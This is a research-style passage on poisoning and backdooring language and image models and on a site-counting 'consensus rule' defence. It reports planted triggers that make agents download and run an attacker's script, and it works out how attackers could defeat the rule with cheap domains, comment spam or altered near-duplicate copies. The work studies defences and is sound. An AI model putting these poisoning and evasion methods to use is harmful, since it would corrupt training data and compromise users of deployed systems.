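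*Homeopathic Learning* contains the clearest case of dilution. With 500 poisoned examples, close to the minimum needed to plant the backdoor, adding clean data weakened the backdoor once the average batch held less than one poisoned example. With 1,500, the rate of German answers still peaked at between 42% and 62% in every run, even with 400,000 clean examples added and an average of 0.48 poisoned examples per batch. Extra clean data may therefore defeat an attacker who has barely enough poisoned examples, but not one who has three times as many. Clean data can even help the attacker. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, it gave the planted response at most 4% of the time.

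This limit of one poisoned example per batch does not seem to apply to pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from web text. Souly and colleagues spread 250 documents over 260 billion tokens, so most batches must have contained none, and the backdoor still worked. Nobody appears to have published a failed replication of their pretraining result. But their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, is small by current standards, and it is an extrapolation to say that 250 documents would be enough for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

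### What survives until release

A backdoor is of little use to an attacker if later training removes it. Souly and colleagues tested whether the language-switching backdoor would survive by training the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, and with Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. This test favours the defender because the new examples directly contradict the planted behaviour, and a real developer would not know which behaviour to contradict. The researchers did not give their gibberish models any such training. The best evidence that a gibberish backdoor survives later training still comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used at least twice as many poisoned tokens.

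*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is also much simpler than most things an attacker would want, so the 250-document result does not by itself prove that the same number could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more realistic attack. They trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's website. In one version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at that company might type without the attacker's help. The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious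 command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The figure was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter one. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest agent's figure was only 10.5%.

The most effective poison took the form of ordinary technical documents that mention the rule in passing, such as a note on a software fix. The researchers compared these with sample conversations in which an assistant answers the trigger with the command. With the file-path trigger, the largest agent reached 92.7% after training on the documents and 3.2% after training on the conversations. A filter that looks for odd formatting would probably miss the documents.

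But 0.1% of this corpus is about half a million documents. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string as trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. Those 2,500 short documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than the 250 long ones that reliably produced gibberish in a much larger model. A harmful command that survives agent training therefore seems to take far more poison than gibberish does, though nobody has measured how much. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of data, so their results cannot show whether this behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the corpus. They also write that the backdoors of Souly and colleagues survive later training, but Souly and colleagues' paper does not show this.

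### Triggers that never appear in the corpus

A developer might hope to find a backdoor by searching the corpus for strange triggers. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, taught models to respond to a secret prompt with a secret response when neither was anywhere in the training data. They took a cleanly trained model and calculated how its parameters would change if it trained on the secret pair. Then they searched for other texts that would change the parameters in nearly the same direction. In symbols, they looked for a text x that maximises

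cos(∇L(secret), ∇L(x)),

where ∇L stands for the direction of the change and the cosine is 1 when the two directions coincide. A model that trains on enough of these texts moves towards the secret without ever seeing it.

Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers wanted to help dataset owners prove that somebody had trained on their data, so their standard for success was lower than an attacker's would be. They mostly checked whether the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely continuations, not whether the model would write it. The attacker also needs to know the target's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The poisoned texts were incoherent, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. More fluent versions would be a serious problem for anyone searching for triggers,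 but less of a problem for a consensus rule, which rejects a text because few websites carry it, regardless of its purpose.

### Opinions that honest pages dispute

In all these backdoor attacks, little of the other training data contradicts the poisoned examples. No legitimate page explains what should follow a meaningless string, and the planted apple picture appeared nowhere else in the dataset, so it had no legitimate caption to contradict the false one. An attacker who wants to change what a model says about a well-known subject has to compete with legitimate pages on that subject, and a larger corpus contains more of those pages.

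If an attacker plants b pages on a subject that m honest pages also discuss, the poisoned share of those pages is b/(b + m). With 250 poisoned pages and 10,000 honest ones, the share is 2.4%, and if the corpus grows tenfold, it drops to 0.25%. For a rare trigger, m is zero, so the share is 100% whatever the size of the corpus. Models do not learn simply by counting pages, but this difference is a good reason not to assume that 250 documents could also change a widely held belief.

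Zhang and colleagues tested the poisoning of beliefs only with 0.1% poison. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested as little as 0.001% in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They wrote short texts that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, and mixed them into the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Then they measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement in favour of the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. For the largest model, this was 52.5% of the time without poison, 63.7% with 0.001% and 71.2% with 0.01%. Increasing the poison to 0.1% added almost nothing. Graf and colleagues also estimate that an attempt to comment on a randomly chosen page from Common Crawl has about a 0.13% chance of getting the text into a training corpus.

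The number of poisoned tokens seems to matter more than their share here too. Graf and colleagues used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so 0.01% poison for the 65-million-parameter model was about 260,000 tokens, and 0.001% for the 709-million-parameter model was about 284,000. The larger model trained on eleven times as much clean text with nearly the same amount of poison, yet its preference shifted by 11.1 percentage points, compared with 9.5 for the smaller one. This is some evidence that clean text dilutes the poison less than the calculation above suggests, but the larger model may have learned more from each example. The poison for each pair of names also came from only 40 short texts, repeated many times, and the test statements closely resembled them, so the models may have learned particular wording more than an opinion.

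Later instruction training on clean data removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. With 0.1% poison, it cut the shift from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the 65-million-parameter model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in agents, where larger models kept more of the planted behaviour. These results are also hard to reconcile with the lasting shifts that Zhang and colleagues found in models of up to 7 billion parameters, though their poison covered 100 different comparisons and their later training was different.

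An attacker can avoid most of the competition by choosing a subject that hardly anyone writes about, such as a new product or a little-known person. Then m is close to zero, and a few hundred pages may be enough again.

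## The consensus rule and how to set its threshold

If a few hundred pages can plant a backdoor, a developer who accepts every page on the web is trusting anyone who can put up a few hundred pages. The consensus rule forces the attacker to get the same content onto several websites. Let N(x) be the number of independent sources that carry an item x. The rule is then

accept x if N(x) ≥ k,

where k is the threshold. Sources are independent if they are not under common control and did not copy the item from one another or from a common origin. At k = 1 the rule accepts everything.

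Nobody appears to have published an implementation or a test of this rule for training data since Carlini and colleagues suggested it and the NSA and its partners endorsed it. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues suggested that developers treat comments separately from the rest of a page, be more suspicious of pages where anyone can post, and compare snapshots of the same page over time, but they did not suggest consensus. For now, k has to be calculated using some inputs that are guesses.

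### One site, one vote

N(x) counts websites, not pages. An attacker who buys one expired domain can publish a poisoned document at a thousand addresses on it, but N(x) is still 1, so a threshold of 2 rejects the document. The same threshold would have rejected the domain squatter's advertisement in CC3M, which appeared under many captions but on only one domain.

The apple experiment shows why the rule has to count the image and its caption together. A developer who counted only the planted picture would have found it on several domains and might have accepted it. But hardly any exact pair of that picture and a caption would have reached even k = 2. If the developer instead counted the picture with any caption that mentions apples, the attack would work again.

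The rule also needs to define a website as a registered domain, such as example.com. A domain's owner can create any number of names under it (a.example.com, b.example.com) for free, so an attacker could easily defeat a rule that counted each name separately. The drawback is that thousands of unrelated blogs hosted under one company's domain may have to count as one website.

### Agreement as evidence against honest mistakes

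Counting websites makes most sense for errors that nobody intended. If a site is r times likelier to carry a genuine item than a false one, each independent site that carries the item multiplies the odds that it is genuine by r:

odds after k sites = odds before × r^k.

With r = 4 and k = 3, even odds become 64 to 1, a probability of about 98.5%. If only one candidate item in ten is genuine to begin with, three agreeing sites raise the odds to about 7 to 1. Multiplying the odds this way is wrong if one site copied from another, because the copy adds little or no evidence.

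The threshold a developer needs depends heavily on r, which nobody seems to have measured for web pages. Getting from even odds to 1,000 to 1 takes 5 sites if r is 4, 10 if r is 2, and 18 if r is 1.5.

The formula also leaves out the sites that do not carry the item. If 1,000 sites could carry it, a genuine item might appear on four of them on average and a false one on one. When the item appears on exactly three, each of the other 997 is slight evidence against it, because a site is slightly more likely to carry a genuine item than a false one. Counting those sites reduces the odds that the item is genuine from 64:1 to about 3:1. On an obscure subject, where a genuine item appears on 0.4 sites on average and a false one on 0.1, the sites without it matter much less, and three sites still give odds of about 47:1.

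If honest mistakes were the only concern, a developer could set a lower threshold for obscure subjects than for popular ones, but an attacker also has the fewest honest pages to compete with on obscure subjects.

Downey, Etzioni and Soderland (2005), in *A Probabilistic Model of Redundancy in Information Extraction*, used repetition to judge whether information extracted from text was correct. On tasks with labelled examples, their model did about as well as two standard classification methods, support vector machines and logistic regression. This result gives some reason to think that repetition can help separate correct statements from mistaken ones, but it is not evidence about statements that someone repeated on purpose.

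### When an attacker chooses the sites

An attacker who knows the threshold k puts the item on as many sites as the rule requires. Raising k makes a genuine item less likely to pass, but has no effect on a planted one as long as the attacker can place it on enough sites.

Even a few such attackers greatly change the odds. In the example below, half of all candidate items are genuine, and the developer finds the item on all k sites checked. Each site has a 40% chance of carrying a given genuine item and a 10% chance of carrying a given honest mistake, so r is again 4. In the last column, one false item in 1,000 comes from an attacker who has placed it on all k sites.

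| Sites checked, all carrying the item (k) | Odds that the item is genuine, honest mistakes only | Odds with one false item in 1,000 planted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 15 to 1 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 4 | 256 to 1 | 23 to 1 |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 6 | 4,096 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

When three sites must agree (k = 3), 6.4% of genuine items, 0.1% of honest mistakes and all planted items pass. Planted items then make up about half of the false items that pass, so the odds that a passing item is genuine are half what they would be without planting. Raising the threshold above three removes mostly genuine items, so planted items make up a growing share of what is left. At k = 6, the developer is no better off than with a single site.

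These numbers are invented, and different ones could change the best threshold. But for any attacker who could always meet the threshold, the odds would still peak and then fall as k increases. Raising k beyond that peak helps only if it makes some attackers give up, so the developer needs to know how much each extra site costs an attacker.

### Pages, sites and money

To plant n items at threshold k, an attacker needs n × k pages but only k sites. For the 250 documents that were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor, a threshold of 5 means 1,250 pages on five sites. Software can generate the pages and one cheap server can host all five sites, so the main expense is the domain names. If a domain costs $12 a year, the attacker pays $60 a year, and raising the threshold from 5 to 20 adds only $180.

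The attacker may not need 1,250 pages. If the developer keeps every copy of an accepted document, the model trains on each one at least five times. The attacker could then write 50 documents, put each on five sites, and get 250 poisoned examples into the corpus with 250 pages, the same number as without the rule. Nobody seems to have tested whether 50 documents repeated five times work as well as 250 different ones, but Graf and colleagues shifted their models' preferences with only 40 short texts repeated many times. Deduplicating after counting the sites avoids this problem.

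### Limiting how many items a site can vouch for

The attack is cheap because the same five sites vouch for all 250 documents. A developer could limit each site to vouching for at most c items. The attacker needs n × k votes in total and gets c from each site, so the number of sites becomes

s = n × k / c,

rounded up, and never less than k. With c = 10, planting 250 documents at k = 5 takes 125 sites. The costs below again assume $12 per domain per year.

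| Threshold (k) | Pages for 250 documents | Sites with no limit | Yearly cost | Sites if each may vouch for 10 items | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 2 | $24 | 50 | $600 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 5 | $60 | 125 | $1,500 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 10 | $120 | 250 | $3,000 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 20 | $240 | 500 | $6,000 |

The limit makes the attack 25 times as expensive at every threshold in the table, a much bigger effect than raising k from 5 to 20. It also severely restricts honest sites. An encyclopedia with millions of articles could vouch for only ten of them, the same number as a newly registered site.

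It would also shrink the whole corpus. The 33.1 million domains in the August 2026 Common Crawl release could supply at most 331 million votes, enough at k = 5 to accept 66 million items, or about 3% of the number of pages in the release. With the same settings, the 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M could supply enough votes to accept at most 11.2 million captioned images.

Even these totals assume that honest sites cast their votes for the same items, which they have no reason to do. If five sites with 1,000 pages each all carry an article, and the developer picks ten pages at random from each site to count, the chance that all five votes go to that article is one in ten billion. The developer would have to search for the combination of votes that accepts the most items, whereas the attacker has already arranged 125 sites so that no vote is wasted. A strict limit may therefore reject a larger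 share of honest content than of poison.

A limit that grows with the size of a site would restrict encyclopedias less, but it would be easy to get around. If the limit were 1% of a site's pages, the attacker could add machine-written filler until each of the five sites had 25,000 pages, and all 250 documents would pass. A limit based on how many other sites link to a domain would be harder to inflate. But Carlini and colleagues point out that attackers already routinely buy expired domains to exploit the trust built up under previous owners, and old links are part of that trust.

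### Getting votes from other people's sites

All of these costs assume that the attacker must own the sites. Graf and colleagues studied an alternative, posting the text as a comment on other people's pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from a 2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. In a simulation, they replaced existing comments with their own text and processed the pages as a developer would. The comment survived text extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the pages where it did also passed the quality filters.

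A comment planted on a page that already has comments has about a 4% chance of reaching the corpus. At k = 5, the attacker needs 1,250 successful comments, which takes about 32,000 attempts. The real number would be higher, because the successes will not fall evenly across the 250 texts and the crawler may not return to every page. That is still a small job for automated software. In the researchers' tests on their own copies of WordPress, the publishing system behind 85.2% of the pages with comments, all three automated methods could post without logging in.

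They tried this only on their own copies, with default settings that allowed anonymous comments. Many real sites have spam protection that a scan of stored pages cannot detect, so the 4% is probably too high. But if the attack works at all, a limit of ten items per site hardly affects it, because the attacker can spread 1,250 comments over 1,250 websites with unrelated owners. A developer who checked only who owns the sites would conclude that the comments were independent, even though one person wrote them all. Removing comments before counting would stop this version of the attack, but would also discard any useful text in them.

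### The comparison with blockchains

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes the classic version of the agreement problem that blockchains face. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and the commander and any of the lieutenants may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the commander's order.

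With three generals and one traitor, agreement can't be guaranteed. Suppose a loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat". The loyal lieutenant can't tell which of them is lying, because the messages would be the same either way. Adding a fourth general solves the problem. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant receives the true order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, so following the majority works even when the traitor reports a different order. Lamport and colleagues proved that, in general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors.

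A developer who counts websites has an easier task in two ways. The crawler fetches each page directly, so it does not rely on one site's report of what another published. The developer also does not need to agree with anyone else on a decision. If an attacker controls f sites, a threshold of f + 1 is enough to guarantee that at least one site outside the attacker's control carries the item.

But the generals know how many of them there are and who sent each message. A web crawl provides neither kind of information, because it records which domain a page came from but not who controls the domain. Lamport and colleagues also showed that unforgeable signatures let the generals cope with any number of traitors. Signatures would not help here, because one person can control five domains and sign for each of them.

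Most websites also don't vote, because for almost any item, nearly all domains carry nothing relevant. If all 33.1 million domains in the August crawl were generals, the 3f + 1 formula would tolerate about 11 million traitors, but the consensus rule requires agreement among only k sites, not two thirds of the web. The attacker's five sites may be the only ones that contain a meaningless trigger string, in which case every vote on it comes from the attacker.

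### Posing as many sites

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many participants in a system that counts participants. The name comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which covers networks of computers that know one another only through messages. Douceur argued that such a network can never rule out the attack under realistic conditions without a trusted authority to check identities.

Two of his results apply directly to websites. The first is that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pose as at least ρ participants (rounded down). On the web, the weakest honest participant may be somebody paying for a single domain, so an attacker with 125 times as much money can have 125 domains. Domain fees are still a better obstacle than some that Douceur considers, because money spent on one domain can't be spent on another. If a network instead makes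 newcomers solve a computational puzzle, an attacker can use the same computer for one identity after another, unless everyone has to solve their puzzles at the same time.

The other result concerns vouching, where a developer can start with a few trusted sites and accept any new site that q accepted sites recommend, for example by linking to it. Once attackers control q accepted sites, they can use them to get any number of others accepted. A larger q is therefore safer, but it also makes it harder for honest new sites to get in.

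*Permissionless Consensus* (2023) proves a more general result. When anyone can join and nothing limits the attackers' combined resources, no procedure can guarantee Byzantine agreement if any fraction of the participants, however small, may be dishonest, even if messages always arrive on time and every participant is always present. Blockchains avoid this problem by tying influence to a scarce resource. Bitcoin uses computing work, because anyone who could obtain many internet addresses would win a vote that counted addresses. The consensus rule counts domains, which are limited only by their price of a few dollars a year.

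The web has a central authority of sorts. Douceur notes that systems which identify computers by domain name rely, often implicitly, on ICANN, the organisation that coordinates such names. But that system only ensures that each name has one holder at a time, whereas a vote needs a guarantee that one holder cannot have many names. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach with the potential to eliminate the attack completely, and the authority would have to ensure that everyone has exactly one identity. No authority does this for people who publish websites.

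The simple consensus rule gives every domain one vote, which is a weakness. The computer scientist Jonathan Traupman cites a proof that a reputation system is theoretically open to Sybil attacks if swapping the participants' names makes no difference to their reputations, as is the case under this rule. A developer could give some domains more weight, but would then need a reason to trust them more. Consensus was meant to spare developers that decision, but the proof suggests that they cannot avoid it entirely.

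### Working back from a budget

A developer can still choose the threshold k by deciding what kind of attacker to keep out. An attacker with a budget B can control B/p sites if each site costs p, so k must be larger than B/p. At $12 a domain, $1,000 buys 83 domains, so k would have to be at least 84, and very little honest content is likely to appear on that many independent sites.

A limit of ten items per site sharply lowers the threshold needed. At k = 4, planting 250 documents would take 100 sites and cost $1,200, which is over the budget. But the attacker could stay within the budget by using 83 sites, whose 830 votes are enough for 207 documents. In the pretraining experiments, the gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, so 207 might well be enough. A careful developer would base the calculation on 100 documents, which requires k = 9 with the limit in place.

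The alternative is to make each site more expensive to fake. A developer could count only domains that have had the same owner for at least five years, using the purchase dates in public registration records. Each site would then cost the attacker $60 in fees and take five years to qualify, so $1,000 would buy 16 sites. That would lower the threshold from 84 to 17 without limiting how many items a site can support. However, it would exclude every honest site less than five years old, and it would not stop an attacker who breaks into an old site or leaves comments on it.

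## Deciding when two pages carry the same content

Before counting how many sites carry an item, a developer has to decide what makes two copies the same. Websites rarely repeat each other exactly. They may crop a photograph, shorten its caption, or rewrite the article around it. If the developer counts only exact copies, few legitimate items will be matched on a second site, but if anything similar counts, an attacker's pages may be accepted as support for one another.

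Carlini and colleagues set the condition that a developer must know how content is "consumed, vectorized, and deconflicted" in training. They don't expand on this, but existing datasets suggest what the three words could mean in practice.

The form in which a model trains on content can differ from the published one. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes a download process that resizes every image to 256 × 256 pixels, so a large and a small version of one photograph can reach the model as nearly the same picture although the files differ. Some training methods also change the published pairs of images and captions. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) describes a defence that matches images to captions again, which requires extra computation. A developer who trains that way gains less from knowing that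 ten websites agree on the original pair.

Vectorizing means turning items into lists of numbers, as CLIP does, and two items that look different to a person may get similar lists. Deconflicting means resolving disagreements between copies. One experiment in *DataComp* (2023) grouped duplicate images, whose captions could differ, and kept only the copy that CLIP scored as the best match for its caption. A developer who does the same should count votes for the surviving caption, since votes for the picture alone are no evidence of which caption is right.

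### Matching pictures and captions

Deduplication in LAION-400M removed an entry only if both its image address and its caption matched another entry's. The same picture with the same caption at a second address stayed in, which suits a method that counts each website's copy as a vote. But if two websites displayed a picture from one shared address under the same caption, only one entry remained and a vote was lost.

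The strictest way to compare two pictures is with a cryptographic hash, but a site that had resized the photograph would then not count as a vote for it. With a perceptual hash, the site would usually count. According to COYO-700M's page on Hugging Face, its makers removed an image-caption pair as a duplicate if both the perceptual hash and the caption text matched those of another pair. The same test could be used to count votes, but an attacker could craft a harmful picture to match a popular photograph's perceptual hash and give it the same caption. The votes of every honest site that shows the photograph under that caption would then count for the harmful picture too.

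The usual alternative is to compare embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that a trained model produces for an item, and similar content gets similar embeddings. Developers commonly measure closeness by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. For the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. These would match at a cutoff of 0.95 but not at 0.97. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more.

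Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) show in *SemDeDup* that lowering the similarity cutoff changes what counts as a match. At the strictest settings, the matched pictures looked identical. Slightly looser settings also matched different crops and colourings of the same original, and still looser ones matched different photographs of similar things, such as two golden retrievers in two parks. A crop should count as a vote, but a photograph of a second retriever probably shouldn't, because it is at best indirect evidence that the first dog's caption is correct.

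A cutoff also creates chains of matches. Suppose the embeddings of three pictures lie at angles of 0, 15 and 30 degrees. Each neighbouring pair has a similarity of 0.97, but the similarity of the first and last is only 0.87. With a cutoff of 0.95, software that merges every matching pair would put all three in one group. An attacker could therefore link a harmful image to a popular one by adding a picture whose embedding lies between theirs. Counting only the copies that match the item directly avoids this.

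Abbas and colleagues ignored captions when looking for duplicates, which is fine for saving computing time but would be a bad way to count how many sites agree. One group in their data held about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon, presumably paired with the captions of the pictures it replaced. An image-only count could therefore rate some of the dataset's most useless pairs among its best supported. Requiring identical captions would be too strict, because many of the duplicates were product photographs that several shops displayed with slightly different wording. A sensible rule would probably be strict about the picture and somewhat looser about the caption.

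### Matching text

An exact comparison misses a match if the two texts differ by even a single character, so developers also look for near-duplicates. *SEDD* (2025) describes MinHash as a standard method for finding them. MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity of two documents, which is the number of pieces they share divided by the number of distinct pieces in the two combined.

The sentences "the red bridge opened in May" and "the red bridge closed in May" share five of the seven distinct words in the two sentences, so with single words as the pieces, their Jaccard similarity is 5/7, or 0.71. MinHash gives every word an arbitrary number, keeps only the smallest in each sentence, then repeats this with new numbers.

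| Word | Appears in | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | Both | 41 | 12 | 66 |
| red | Both | 17 | 44 | 52 |
| bridge | Both | 62 | 30 | 5 |
| in | Both | 53 | 9 | 81 |
| May | Both | 35 | 26 | 47 |
| opened | First sentence | 29 | 71 | 38 |
| closed | Second sentence | 8 | 58 | 20 |
| *Smallest, first sentence* | | 17 | 9 | 5 |
| *Smallest, second sentence* | | 8 | 9 | 5 |

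The lowest numbers match in two out of three rounds. In any round, each of the seven words is equally likely to have the lowest number, and the two sentences' lowest numbers match exactly when that word is one of the five they share. The chance of a match is therefore 5/7, the same as the Jaccard similarity. With enough rounds, software can estimate the similarity of two long documents from a short list of numbers for each.

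To avoid comparing every pair of documents, developers put the numbers into buckets of b numbers each and look for documents with at least one identical bucket. With r buckets, two documents of similarity J match with probability

P = 1 − (1 − J^b)^r.

*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) reports using 40 buckets of 20 numbers. By this formula, documents with a similarity of 0.9 match 99.4% of the time, those at 0.8 match 37% of the time, and those at 0.7 only 3%. (The paper gives 92.5% for a similarity of 0.9, which is the result for 20 buckets.)

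Near-duplicate matching works well for removing repeats but is risky for counting votes, because two near-duplicates can contradict each other, as the bridge sentences do. The problem is worse on a full page. Suppose an attacker copies a 1,000-word article that many honest sites carry and inserts one false sentence of 12 words. If the pieces are runs of three words, the original has 998 of them and the altered copy shares 996. The two pages have 1,012 different pieces between them, so their similarity is 0.98 and MinHash will almost certainly match them. Every honest copy of the article then counts as a vote for the altered page.

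The result depends on how the developer resolves differences within the group. The Japanese corpus includes only the most recently crawled page of each matching pair. With that policy, an attacker who publishes last could replace the original with the altered copy. A developer could instead count how many sites support each sentence or paragraph and keep only the passages that enough sites share. The inserted sentence would then have support from only one site, but so would anything that an honest site had added.

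Matching by meaning catches agreement that MinHash misses, such as a translation or a thorough rewrite. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses both methods, comparing first shared runs of words and then embeddings. Fixed similarity cutoffs such as 0.95 removed too many documents that were close but not redundant, so the pipeline uses a weighted vote for similarities between 0.90 and 1. A false match in deduplication removes a good page from the corpus, but false matches are a greater concern when counting websites that agree, because they credit a page with support that the other site didn't give.

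*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that documents with the same meaning push a model's parameters in increasingly similar directions as models become more capable, while smaller models respond more to shared words. So ten rewordings of a false statement may affect a large model much like ten copies. An exact-match rule would reject all ten because each has only one vote, while matching by meaning would combine them into one item with ten votes.

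The loosest option is to count agreement on a claim. Software would reduce each page to statements such as "the bridge opened in 1932" and count the sites that make each one, much as Downey and colleagues did with extracted facts. Honest sites could then support one another even if they worded the claim differently. But much training text, such as a poem or a trigger followed by gibberish, makes no claim that other sites could confirm. The developer would have to decide what to do with such pages, and accepting them by default would let the gibberish backdoor through.

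### The apple picture under different rules

The apple attack on LAION-400M, which paired one picture with 1,000 captions, would pass some of these matching rules and fail others. This prediction uses invented numbers, because Carlini and colleagues did not run a consensus rule on their poisoned data.

Suppose the picture shows a teapot, the 1,000 entries are on 40 domains, and no two captions are identical. Sixty of the captions, on 12 of the domains, are about apple pie. Others are about orchards or the computer company. The developer requires five domains (k = 5) and checks one of the apple-pie entries.

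| What has to match | Domains that support the entry | Result at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same picture and identical caption | 1 | Rejected |
| Same picture and a caption with a similar meaning | 12 | Accepted |
| Same picture and any caption containing "apple" | 40 | Accepted |
| Same picture, whatever the caption | 40 | Accepted |

Under the looser rules, each poisoned entry's support comes entirely from other poisoned entries. Matching captions by meaning would still reject some of the 1,000 poisoned entries, because an unusual caption might have no close match on four other domains. Nobody knows whether the remaining entries would be enough to fool the model.

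The identical-caption rule works here mainly because the attacker could not edit the captions in LAION's list. On an open crawl, attackers could make up 200 captions and publish each one with the teapot on the same five domains. That would also give 1,000 poisoned pairs, and all of them would pass the rule.

A developer could also check whether a picture's captions disagree. The captions of an unpoisoned photograph mostly describe one scene, whereas those of the teapot picture describe pies, orchards and computer shops. Only 6% of the teapot's captions are about pie, so a rule that at least half of a picture's captions must agree would reject the original attack. The rule would not stop attackers who write their own captions and keep them consistent.

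### How often images and captions repeat

Repeats are common in image datasets. Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, compressed the dataset's CLIP embeddings and found roughly 700 million duplicate images, about a third of the total. Judging by the uncompressed embeddings, they estimate that 91% of the matches are correct, and they expect the method missed some duplicates. Captions repeat even more often. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that 54% of the captions in LAION-2B-en have an identical copy elsewhere in the dataset. Many of these may be stock phrases. COYO-700M's makers treated heavy repetition as a sign of junk and removed any caption that appeared more than ten times, such as "thumbnail for" and "image for".

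Abbas and colleagues studied a filtered subset of LAION with 440 million images. At a very strict similarity cutoff of 0.99905, 30% of the images had at least one duplicate. At 0.97, half did, and keeping one image from each group of duplicates left 72% of the dataset. The images without duplicates made up 50% of the dataset, so the groups must have contributed the other 22%, which means they averaged a little over two images each. Few groups could have met a threshold of five, even if every copy had been on a different domain.

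*Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (2022) reports that about 64% of more than 8 billion images at Pinterest were near-duplicates. Groups of near-duplicates had six images on average, but the most common size was two. All of these copies were on one platform, so they would count as a single vote.

None of these studies counts how many different domains carry each image, and nobody appears to have published such a count for image-caption pairs. LAION-400M's files are not enough to produce one, because they leave out the address of the page where each image and caption appeared together. The image's own address does not reliably identify the website that published the pair, since many shops may store their photographs with one hosting company, and one shop may use several. Identifying those websites would require going back to the Common Crawl records.

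The paper on the Japanese text corpus attributes its repeated pages partly to Common Crawl's repeated visits to the same websites. After duplicates were removed, fewer than 20% of the pages collected around 2020 were left. A developer who pools several Common Crawl releases to find more agreement will therefore find many copies of the same page from a single site.

### Comparing a pair with its neighbours

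A softer approach doesn't require copies at all. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, check whether a pair resembles other material in the dataset. They train a CLIP model on the suspect data, draw random batches of 2,048 pairs, and measure how far each image's embedding is from its 16th nearest neighbour in the batch. One of their scores compares this distance with the same measurement for the neighbours:

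score(q) = average of d(q)/d(o) over the 16 nearest neighbours o,

where d is the distance to the 16th nearest neighbour. If an image's distance is 0.9 and each neighbour's is 0.3, the score is 3, which suggests an outlier. An honest photograph that appears on only one website can pass as long as the dataset contains others like it.

One of their tests closely resembles the apple attack. They paired a randomly chosen image with captions containing the word "banana", and these pairs made up 0.01% of CC3M. With the better of two model designs, a poisoned pair scored higher than a clean one 99.96% of the time. A cutoff that caught 95% of the poisoned pairs would have flagged 0.06% of the clean ones. Because CC3M had shrunk to 2.3 million working links by then, this means roughly 1,400 false alarms for about 220 poisoned pairs. Removing the most suspicious 10% of the data and retraining cut the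 attack's success rate from 100% to zero, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 16.8% to 16.3%. With RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, two earlier defences that change the training method, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time.

The method did worst when the researchers added a small patch only to images whose captions already named the target. Even with the better model design, catching 95% of these patched images meant flagging about 11% of the clean data. A consensus rule might also have trouble detecting them, because a patched photograph may be similar enough to unaltered copies of the original that the rule counts those copies as votes for it.

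The small random batches matter because, in a search of the whole of LAION-400M, the 1,000 copies of the planted picture would be one another's nearest neighbours, and none would look unusual. A batch of 2,048 would rarely contain two copies. To put many poisoned pictures in the same batch, an attacker would have to control a large share of the dataset, far more than it takes to poison the model. When Huang and colleagues raised the poison to 10% of the data, the score above did little better than chance, but using 256 neighbours instead of 16 restored almost perfect detection. In LAION-400M, 10% would be about 41 million images. The researchers did not test an attacker who surrounds the poison with harmless-looking pictures.

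They also ran the detector on CC3M without adding any poison. Among the highest-scoring images was a notice saying that the picture was no longer available, the kind of placeholder that could score highly in an image-only vote. They found similar pictures of a birthday cake that appeared 798 times, always with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". They suspected that models had learned the cake as an accidental backdoor. To test this, they searched for a pattern that would make a model connect any image with that caption. The pattern worked on 92% of test images with their own model and 99% with a public OpenCLIP model.

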